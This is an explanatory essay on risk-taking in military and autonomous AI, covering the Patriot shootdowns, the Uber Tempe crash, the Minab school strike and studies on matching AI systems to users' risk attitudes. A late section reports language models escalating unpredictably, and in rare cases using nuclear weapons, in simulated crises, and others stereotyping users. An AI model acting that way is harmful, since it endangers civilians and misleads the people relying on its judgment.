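An organisation can make people act more cautiously or boldly without changing their attitudes, because it influences the consequences they face for a mistake. The risk people accept also depends heavily on who would be harmed. In a 2016 study that Galliott and Wyatt cite, Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48 to 27 percent when the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones. Among the Australian trainees, 83 to 89 percent considered it important that autonomous systems could reduce harm to their own forces, allies and civilians. Fewer than 12 percent gave the same importance to reducing harm to enemy combatants.

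Troops whose lives depend on a weapon may accept less risk from it than the people who supply it do. Lushenko cites research in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground troops were under fire. A developer far from the battlefield faces no such danger. That distance might make the harm seem less real, or it might remove the pressure to accept a doubtful weapon because an enemy is nearby.

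Blame is another incentive. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results were equally bad. Suppose, as before, that a fleet of drones would prevent 14 deaths a month and cause 2 by mistake. An official receives one unit of blame for each death the drones cause, but only a tenth of a unit for each death they could have prevented. Approval then brings 2 units of blame a month and delay brings 1.4, so an official who wants to avoid blame will delay, resulting in a net 12 more deaths a month. If the blame for each preventable death doubles to a fifth of a unit, delay brings 2.8 units and the official will approve the drones.

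The January 2026 memorandum's instruction to leaders to treat slowness as the greater danger may have this kind of effect. But officials who face too little blame for accidents have an equally bad incentive, because they may approve a fleet that kills more people than it saves.

Approval from a higher authority can also make a risk easier to accept. Officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI trusted the technology more, although the evidence was statistically weak. Lushenko suggests that such approval may shield commanders from blame. A commander with that protection might accept a risk they would otherwise refuse.

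Careers and contracts create similar pressures, but the evidence about them is thinner. An officer whose promotion depends on fielding a system by a certain date has a reason to accept a weak test result, and one whose career depends on crewed aircraft has a reason to doubt a drone that might replace those aircraft. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists cultural inertia among the obstacles to military AI in the United States, alongside testing requirements and oversight. A company paid on delivery gains by finishing tests early, while one that must pay for every wrongful attack gains by testing longer.

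Voss and Ryseff (2022), in *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*, compared official documents from both communities. They found the widest gaps in sense of duty and hierarchy, and much more agreement on other values, including those associated with innovation. These findings do not show which side accepts more risk, and official documents describe the culture leaders want, which may not be the one they have. But hierarchy can affect who gets to object. An engineer in a software company may be able to argue with a manager about an error rate, while a junior officer may have to accept a superior's decision.

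These groups may also have few chances to discover that they disagree. According to Seraphin and Miles, the military sometimes writes the requirements for a new system without coordinating closely with policymakers or technical experts. Their interviewees added that when the groups do meet, policy and military voices often drown out the technical ones. An engineer may therefore receive a required error rate without learning what the commander fears, and the commander may never hear why the engineer considers it unrealistic.

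## What goes wrong when each stage relies on another stage's caution?

Developers, commanders and operators who rarely talk to one another have to guess how careful the others will be. Suppose the developers of the hypothetical drone choose the looser classifier setting, which detects 18 of the 20 launchers and raises about 10 false alarms per mission. Operators rejected 80 percent of false alarms in tests, so the developers expect the drone to attack about 2 vehicles per mission that are not launchers. But the operator trained on an earlier version and believes the drone uses the stricter setting, which raises only about 1 false alarm. The operator therefore rejects only 20 percent of the false alarms, and the drone attacks about 8 vehicles that are not launchers.

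| | Launchers attacked | Wrongful attacks | Launchers per wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers expected | 16.2 | 2 | 8.1 |
| What the operator expected | 14 | 0.8 | 17.5 |
| What happened | 18 | 8 | 2.3 |

Someone who thinks a wrongful attack is 5 times as bad as a surviving launcher would be willing to use either the drone the developers had in mind or the one the operator had in mind, but should not use the actual drone.

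The developers' estimate holds only if operators approve the same share of false alarms whatever they believe about the drone. The operator expected fewer false alarms than there were and approved more of them. Both choices looked reasonable to those who made them, because the developers had a real test result and approving readily would have made sense at the stricter setting.

The same ignorance can make a weapon too cautious. If developers choose the stricter setting in case operators are careless, and the operator approves only 53 percent of launchers in case the developers were careless, the drone attacks about 7 launchers and leaves 13.

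### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks and can launch missiles at them automatically. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

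In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Designers had based the classification criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter, given the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew sent the coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed without alerting its pilots. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little information about other air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

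Patriot's designers had assumed heavy missile attacks, in which a slow response could be fatal. But according to *Patriot System Performance*, a 2005 summary by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot crews engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Many batteries could see the same aircraft, so the computers had millions of chances to misclassify a friendly one, and even a very low error rate could produce a few disasters.

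Commanders assumed that the coded radio signals would protect friendly aircraft from such errors. The board found that the signals performed poorly and had already done so in many training exercises. It was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix.

The F/A-18's loss involved a different misunderstanding, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). Patriot crews saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers from standby to "ready". The officer meant to prepare for a possible launch and assumed that a person would still make the final decision. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

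John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years, studied the shootdowns for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he wrote that tests had revealed classification errors long before the war, but neither software changes nor crew training had adequately dealt with them. Developers had relied on the crew to catch the computer's errors, while the Army had trained crews in routine drills that did not prepare them to do so. This is an expert's interpretation and does not measure the effect of each cause, but it fits both official inquiries. In the Tornado case, the assumption that an operator would recognise a misclassified aircraft in time proved wrong.

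### A test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's data and an interior camera recorded what the software and the safety driver did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report in 2019. The chain of decisions is therefore much clearer than in most military cases.

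| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The car's radar detects Herzberg |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognises an emergency but delays braking |
| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 seconds before | The driver takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | The driver brakes |

The software first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. It discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not detect that she was crossing the car's path. Its developers had not allowed for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

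Uber's developers had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over. But the car did not alert the driver until the second had passed, so the developers were relying on the driver to be watching the road already.

The delay probably made the collision much worse. When the software detected the emergency, Herzberg was about 23 metres ahead and the car was travelling at roughly 43 miles per hour. At the hardest braking Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared, the car needed about 27 metres to stop. If the brakes had responded at once, the car would still have hit her, but at less than 20 miles per hour instead of 39. Even after the delay, the software did not brake hard, because its developers had reserved hard braking for collisions it could prevent entirely.

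Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the self-driving software was in control, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Managers weakened the remaining safeguard by reducing the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017 and rarely reviewing the interior video that could have revealed inattention. On the night of the crash, the driver was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of drivers among the contributing factors. The driver relied on the software to notice hazards, the developers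 relied on the driver to handle hazards it noticed late, and the managers rarely checked whether the driver was paying attention.

### The school in Minab

Military planners can also rely on one another's caution when software only helps them choose targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other reports give totals from about 150 to 175.

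American forces planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified which unit was best placed to hit a target, and suggested munitions and routes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that users can order a strike in the software and watch its effects through surveillance feeds. Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

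The strike does not appear to have involved an autonomous weapon. Former military leaders told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that the Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound next to the school would have been a "deliberate target", one that people select in advance. It probably came from a list the US had compiled over decades.

Video, satellite images and three independent sources gathered by Amnesty International indicate that an air strike hit the school that morning. The school was once inside the compound, but a wall went up between them at some point from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty analysis cited by Air Force Times. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school also had its own website.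 The information that could have prevented the strike was therefore public years beforehand.

By 11 March, The New York Times had reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible for the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the reported use of outdated data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the analyst's note. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the inquiry who blamed old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's retelling of the Bloomberg report, adds that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, had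 expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, but it did not.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. Egypt Independent reported that lawmakers said the investigating officer had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held it since. In July, the Associated Press (2026) quoted an unnamed official as saying the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. The government had not directly accepted blame.

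Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. A source close to Anthropic also told Channel 4 News that Claude had not drawn up target lists (*Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*). The Decoder, however, reported that the model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

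Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI, saying that analysts had failed to notice or record the school. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because software may have had no part in putting the compound on the list even if the staff who approved the strike relied on software to catch an old mistake. If Palantir's statement and the staff's reported expectation are both accurate, the company assumed that its customer would check the data, while some of the customer's staff assumed that the company's software would.

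Commanders also assumed that the target list was current. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically given Iran's navy less attention than its missiles, but the president made the navy a top priority of the war. Planners therefore needed current records of naval sites, which analysts had had little reason to maintain.

Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. According to Albergotti, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images if they had noticed anything odd, but without older images they had little reason to doubt the record. It is not clear whether anyone asked. The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, though several teams would have worked at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target.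 If only one record in a thousand contained a similar error, the US would have hit about one such site that day.

The Pentagon had also removed people whose job was to look for civilians. It ended its civilian-harm programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. That is informed opinion, and a team of ten could have missed one school among 1,000 targets, though it would have had a reason to search for schools.

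*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the Minab strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and another that killed ten civilians in 2021. These cases suggest that AI is not a necessary cause of such mistakes, though faster targeting may still make them more frequent.

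### Passing on assumptions in writing

A short document could have prevented the drone operator's mistake. It would list what each stage needs from the others, with a number wherever possible.

| From | To | What to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Operator | The drone uses the looser setting, so about 10 of its 28 detections will be false |
| Developers | Commander | Expect 2 wrongful attacks per mission, but only if operators reject 80 percent of false alarms |
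| Commander | Developers | One operator will watch three drones |
| Operator | Commander and developers | There is time to check only half of the detections |

The best evidence for this remedy comes from hospitals, where doctors hand patients over at the end of each shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after doctors adopted a standard handover, with training and a written summary. Medical errors fell by 23 percent, and injuries from preventable errors fell by 30 percent. The study had no separate control group, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. Doctors also hand over many patients a week and quickly learn what the next shift needs, whereas a developer may never meet an operator.

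Writing something down does not ensure that the right person reads it, as the analyst's note about Minab shows. The drone operator's screen should display the setting and the expected number of false alarms, because the operator will look at the screen but may never open the document. Targeting software could similarly require someone to compare a target's record with a recent image before it passes the target. This would slow a campaign that strikes 1,000 targets in a day, so commanders would have to decide how old an image may be.

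### Feedback from the field

Developers can correct a wrong assumption only if someone tells them what happened. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

A little checking is enough to reveal a large error. If the drone's developers are right to expect an average of 2 wrongful attacks per mission, 8 or more would occur on only about one mission in 900. A unit that identified every vehicle it hit and found 8 wrongful attacks would therefore know after one mission that something was wrong, provided it knew that the developers had expected 2.

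Hudson argues that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. The drone's unit could adopt such a rule and stop flying after any mission with 6 or more wrongful attacks. If the developers' assumption were right, the rule would stop the drone needlessly after about 2 percent of missions. If the operator were approving 80 percent of false alarms, the rule would have about an 81 percent chance of stopping the drone after the first mission. The rule can't prevent the first disaster, though it can prevent a second, and it doesn't work unless someone can inspect the wreckage.

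Uber's response to the Tempe crash is fairly good evidence that feedback can improve a design. Its engineers removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and changed how the software tracked pedestrians. In a simulation of the same crash, the new software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But it is easier to prevent a repeat of a known crash than to prevent a different one.

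Reports alone may change nothing. Exercises had repeatedly revealed the fault in Patriot's identification signals, yet it persisted. Someone should be required to respond to each report, either by fixing the fault or by recording why the organisation will accept it.

After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These checks address the reported failure directly, and software can compare far more images than a person can. But they could also reproduce the problem if human reviewers rely on them and look less closely. To test for this, the military could plant known errors in its target records and measure how many the software and the reviewers catch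 together.

Lewis says that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. Customers may now have a clearer reason to ask, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes a new focus on civilian protection at Palantir. But offering a feature does not show that it works. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose when American forces introduced early AI targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. Other factors, such as a change in the campaign, could have caused the increase, so the comparison does not prove that AI did. It does show why claims that a feature protects civilians need supporting data from the field.

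### One owner for the total risk

Even with documents and reports, each person may be responsible only for their own part, leaving nobody responsible for the overall result. One official could be answerable for the number of wrongful attacks that the whole arrangement produces. For the drone, that official would need authority over the classifier's setting, the operator's screen and the number of drones each person watches. An official who could only sign documents would also have to rely on other people's caution.

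The most useful thing the owner could do is test all the stages together. Developers could run the actual software with the operators who will use it, under the commander's planned limits, and plant ten false alarms. An operator who normally rejects 80 percent of false alarms would reject at least six of the ten about 97 percent of the time. One who normally rejects 20 percent would do so less than 1 percent of the time, so a single test would probably have exposed the mismatch.

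The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan at the time of the crash. This is consistent with the argument for making someone responsible for safety, but does not prove it, because many organisations without such a person have no fatal accidents. CSIS notes that oversight of Maven has moved between Pentagon offices several times, and that two organisations shared it at one point. This could have made it less clear who should check that users understood the system's limits, though no published finding links these oversight arrangements to Minab.

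Stronger evidence comes from American submarines. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies everything needed to keep water out of a submarine and bring it back to the surface. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one since. That submarine, the USS Scorpion, was not certified. Better technology probably explains some of the improvement, and SUBSAFE does not have to deal with an enemy that changes its tactics.

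SUBSAFE also suggests that a single owner should not have sole authority. The manager responsible for a submarine cannot certify it without the agreement of separate technical and safety authorities. An owner of the drone's total risk would face the same pressure to deliver on time as any other manager, and could lower the estimate of wrongful attacks by assuming that operators reject 90 percent of false alarms instead of 80. Someone who does not answer to the owner should therefore measure the actual rejection rate.

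## Can a system be matched to the risk attitude of the person it acts for?

Even if one official is responsible for the drone's total risk and measures it correctly, commanders will still disagree about how much risk to take on a mission. Developers can give every commander a drone with the same risk attitude, or try to match each drone's risk attitude to its commander's.

Paté-Cornell argues that the system should match the risk attitude of the person who has to make the decision. People can usually check whether a factual claim is right, but no risk attitude is the correct one. A system that recommends or makes decisions has to use someone's risk attitude, and advice based on a stranger's may be of little use.

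In one of her examples, a woman's mammogram was almost clear and a needle biopsy then found no cancer, but the image was still slightly fuzzy. An AI system recommended a surgical test. Its designers had made it cautious, and it apparently relied on the risk to the general population. The patient was less risk-averse, knew her own medical and family history, and had a second opinion. She declined the surgery and was still free of cancer 25 years later.

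The good outcome does not prove that she chose well, since a bad gamble can succeed. She also had information that the system lacked, which could explain the disagreement without any difference in risk attitude.

In Paté-Cornell's military example, autonomous drones attack an American commander's forces. An immediate counterattack might save those forces, while a short delay might give diplomats time to arrange a truce. Suppose the commander would certainly lose 3 ships by counterattacking, while waiting has an 80 percent chance of losing none and a 20 percent chance of losing 10. Waiting loses 2 ships on average, so a risk-neutral commander waits and a sufficiently risk-averse one counterattacks. But if the commander most fears that a counterattack will start a wider war, risk aversion favours waiting. Developers therefore can't work out what the system should do from knowing only that a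 commander is "risk-averse".

An automatic system could make this choice before the commander had time to think. Paté-Cornell concludes that commanders must be able to watch such a system and stop it, though she concedes that this could leave it vulnerable.

In her account, matching requires that someone can find and change the risk attitude inside the system, and that someone knows the decision-maker's. The first requirement is easy to meet if the attitude is a single number in a utility function, but hard if it is spread across the millions of numbers in a neural network. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* proposes a way to shift a language model's attitude by editing its internal activity, without retraining it. Designers may be unable to meet the second requirement at all, because they may not know who will use the system.

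A close match is also not always worth having. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that people sensibly delegate to others whose values differ from theirs, such as financial advisers who charge fees their clients would rather not pay. Suppose a commander thinks a false alarm is 10 times as bad as a miss. A drone built to that ratio misses 6 launchers and raises 1 false alarm, for a total harm of 16, counting each miss as 1. A newer drone, built for someone far more cautious about false alarms, misses 8 launchers but raises only 0.2 false alarms, for a total of 10, so it is better by the commander's own standard despite the mismatch.

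### Three ways to fit a system to a user

Clatterbuck and colleagues examined three methods, each of which needs a different kind of evidence about the user.

In imitation learning, developers train the system on decisions the user has made. The system can copy those decisions directly or infer the goals behind them and apply those goals to new cases. Real decisions are good evidence of a person's attitude, but there are rarely enough of them. If a commander accepted 12 of 20 comparable gambles, the commander's true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. The system may also learn the commander's mistakes, and training it only on the commander's best decisions would leave even fewer examples.

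Users can also tell a system how cautious to be. This works only if they know their own attitude and can describe it, and ordinary language is imprecise. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, instructed GPT-5 and GPT-4 to choose insurance plans for three invented customers with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. On 1,000 test questions per customer, each model picked the correct plan about 89 percent of the time. Both were almost perfect for the two extreme customers, which implies about 70 percent accuracy for the moderate one.

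Mainali and colleagues suggest that it is difficult to describe moderate risk tolerance without borrowing words from the extremes. An older kind of system, which compares each question with stored examples, did somewhat better at moderate levels and can accept any number as its target. The "correct" plans came from a formula fitted to synthetic data, so the experiment shows whether a model can follow an assigned attitude, not whether it can match a real person. The weakness at moderate levels still matters because most people are moderately risk-averse.

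The third method is to show users pairs of options, ask which they prefer and train the system on the answers. Developers can collect hundreds of these answers in an afternoon. But the answers are a poorer guide to a user's risk attitude than real decisions, and they shift with the size of the stakes and the probabilities in the questions. A system that fits them closely may learn patterns specific to those questions instead of the user's risk attitude.

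A risk attitude that a system learns from one kind of decision may also fail to carry over to others. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that language models trained on financial lotteries took on the intended attitude to financial risk, but the training had limited influence on their attitudes to other kinds of risk. Training a drone on a commander's choices about money might bring it no closer to the commander's attitude to losing aircraft.

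Clatterbuck and colleagues also advise against assuming that each user follows one mathematical theory of risk, since the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. They suggest sorting users into a few broad groups by how they describe their general attitude to risk, then refining the fit if better evidence appears. The available data can probably support this modest goal.

### Matching software to medics

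The American military has tested this kind of matching with its own medics. DARPA (2022) announced In the Moment, a research programme on decisions where experts do not agree on a right answer, such as which of several badly wounded people to treat first. Its manager, Turek (2024), defined trust as a person's willingness to delegate such decisions to an algorithm.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe how the programme's evaluators measured four attributes of each medic:

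- how far a casualty's blame for the situation affects their priority
- how far the medic favours casualties from their own unit
- how far the medic puts their own safety first
- whether the medic searches for more casualties or stays with the current ones

The first two concern who deserves care and only the last two involve attitudes to risk, so the programme provides indirect evidence about matching risk attitudes.

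The software company Kitware built one of the decision aids. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and the aid then uses simple arithmetic to select the option whose ratings are closest to the target person's scores. A reviewer can therefore check the ratings separately from the choice.

The evaluators recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. Participants saw decisions by AI systems that matched their own attributes to different degrees. They trusted the better-matched systems more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so matching accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between a matched system and an unadjusted one, they chose the matched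 one 85 percent of the time.

That is a strong preference, but participants had to pick one of the two systems, so it does not show how many would have delegated the decision at all, or whether patients would do better with a matched system. People may like decisions that resemble their own, and a medic who wrongly neglects to search for more casualties may prefer a system that makes the same mistake. Matching can also weaken the operator as a safeguard, since operators are less likely to question choices they would have made themselves.

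The evaluators had some evidence that the attributes measured by the questionnaire also showed in behavior. Medics' scores predicted what they did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated.

DARPA (2023) had planned to spend the second phase on mass-casualty triage. The phase began in April 2025 and, according to Kitware, extended the work to cybersecurity, where a decision may trade secrecy against keeping a network running. The phase's target was to raise the preference for matched systems over unadjusted ones from 60 to 85 percent. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same figures as the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, which would be a much more demanding target.

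British and American defence scientists ran a related trial with medics in October 2025, according to Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making*. The medics learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI. Researchers were still analysing the results when UK Defence Journal published *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*.

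### The attitudes language models already have

A language model has risk tendencies of its own before anyone tries to match it to a user. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models five standard tests of risk attitude and repeated each 100 times. In one test, the model had $10 and chose how much to stake on a bet with a 67 percent chance of losing the stake and a 33 percent chance of winning two and a half times as much. The bet gains about 15 cents per dollar on average, so a risk-neutral player would stake all $10. Some models did, while others staked little or nothing. Each model was fairly consistent across tests, but models from the same family could differ sharply.

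Ouyang and colleagues then trained five models, including GPT-4o and versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral, to be more harmless, helpful and honest. A 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent. The models remained more cautious even when the researchers told them to take more risk.

A company that retrains its model to refuse harmful requests could therefore change the advice a military planner receives about an unrelated risky decision. The planner's staff would have to measure the model's risk attitude again after every update. The Pentagon aims to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time for this testing.

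*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can adopt a particular person's attitude to risk. It proposed a Risk Disparity Score, which measures whether a model's answers show the degree of caution expected of the person it is playing. Models made reasonable choices in simple cases but did worse on more complex economic decisions. Extra training on preferred and rejected answers improved how they handled losses.

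An earlier version of the paper, by Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), reports results for two small models, Llama3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and 400 invented people. Llama classified 94.5 percent of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5 percent of the men. When the models had to choose between gambles and certain sums on each person's behalf, their choices for men and women were almost the same. Llama also gave losses less weight than equal gains, whereas most people do the opposite.

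Both models date from 2024, and far more capable ones now exist. But the gap between the two tasks shows why a developer should not rely on a model's description of a user. A model could describe a commander as cautious and then make risky choices on that commander's behalf. Its description could also be based on a stereotype. *Evaluating AI for Finance* (Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues, 2025) found that models including GPT, Claude and Gemini gave significantly different ratings of investors' risk appetite when attributes such as country and gender changed.

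A model's caution with money may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a war. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented countries in simulated crises. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. Escalation is an imperfect measure of risk attitude, because a model might attack when it expects to be attacked, but it is still a reason to test a model on military decisions before using it for them.

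Tests of whether a system matches a person's risk attitude also have to include unfamiliar situations. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment* (2026) reports that models which made human-like choices in a risky game often stopped doing so in altered versions of it. A model could therefore agree with a commander throughout an exercise but make different choices from them in the first real battle.

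### Whose attitude should count?

A perfect match would still be undesirable if the user were reckless. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose owner likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. Few people would want the car to adopt that habit. A drone matched to a reckless commander would be just as reckless on every mission, with no subordinate who might object.

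The risk attitude a system has to match can also change. A commander may be bold in a planning office and cautious after losing troops, and a new commander may take over halfway through a campaign. Paté-Cornell's example of good matching is Team New Zealand, which won the 2024 America's Cup sailing race with an AI adviser on board. The owner, the skipper and to some degree the crew helped design the adviser, but the skipper's attitude could still change during a race if competitors did unexpectedly well. An army that buys thousands of drones cannot involve every future commander in their design.

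A risk attitude that suits a single decision may also be wrong for a long series of similar ones. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse a single toss but accept 100 of them, because the chance of losing money overall falls from 50 percent to about 7 percent. A commander who would refuse a gamble with one drone might therefore accept it across a large fleet. But this reasoning fails if the drones share a flaw, because their results are no longer independent.

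When many people share one system, it cannot match all their attitudes to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that anyone deciding for people whose risk attitudes are unknown should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a driver who discovers broken seat belts needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to delay the trip for repairs. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this rule overlooks the harm of losing a chance at something better. The rule is even weaker for the drone, because holding fire leaves troops within range of a launcher in danger.

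The most serious objection is that matching a system to its user's risk attitude can endanger other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that speeds to please a passenger who is anxious about being late. Similarly, a drone matched to a commander who is desperate to protect their own troops might attack every vehicle that might be hostile, reducing the risk to the troops by increasing the risk to civilians.

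Paté-Cornell's argument is therefore most persuasive when the losses fall on the decision-maker, as they did on her patient. A commander has a good claim to decide how readily to risk the unit's drones and ammunition. That claim is weaker for the lives of the unit's soldiers and weakest for the lives of civilians, who have no say in choosing the commander.

### An adjustable setting with fixed limits

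One compromise is a setting that users can adjust within limits set by someone else. Paté-Cornell imagines a knob in a self-driving car that lets passengers set their own level of risk aversion. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare such choices to a menu of pension funds. In one of their examples, a conservative fund returned 8.1 percent a year and lost 14 percent at worst, while an aggressive one returned 10 percent and lost 44.4 percent at worst. Savers can compare the two without knowing any mathematics, and the experts who wrote the menu left out funds made up entirely of shares.

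A military version could work the same way. Suppose a commander sends ten drones to attack launchers and can choose among three settings. On the bolder settings, the drones fly lower, so they find more launchers but are exposed to more fire.

| Setting | Average launchers destroyed | Average drones lost | Chance of losing at least half the drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 11 | 2 | 3% |
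| Bold | 13 | 3 | 15% |

This is more useful to a commander than a dial marked with values of a risk-aversion coefficient. But the last column assumes that the enemy shoots down each drone independently. If one ambush destroyed either all ten or none, the chances would be 10, 20 and 30 percent. Developers should therefore base the figures on realistic trials and replace them as field results arrive.

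The limits would cover harm to civilians, and no setting could loosen them. With a 5 percent cap on the chance of attacking a civilian convoy, for example, the drone would reject the earlier wide search at every setting. A commander who did not know about the cap might think the control was broken, so the screen should show when a limit has overridden the setting.

Who can change the setting, and when, also matters. If an operator can switch it to "bold" during a firefight, the setting will reflect that operator's fear or fatigue. Locking it at launch prevents this but stops the commander from responding to new information. A reasonable compromise is to let the operator make the drones more cautious at any time but require the commander's approval to make them bolder. Even then, an operator who makes the drones fly higher to protect them could let a launcher escape and fire.

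Paté-Cornell warns of liability problems if a car crashes while its risk-tolerance knob is set high. The manufacturer could blame the passenger for choosing the setting, and the passenger could blame the manufacturer for offering it. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect courts to produce a patchwork of rulings on AI agents for some time. They argue that moral responsibility depends on what role each party could play. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck in 2016, it could make sense to hold the driver accountable if the driver was supposed to supervise the car. Google accepted some responsibility after one of its cars hit a bus the same year, and in their account the person inside had no way to supervise the car.

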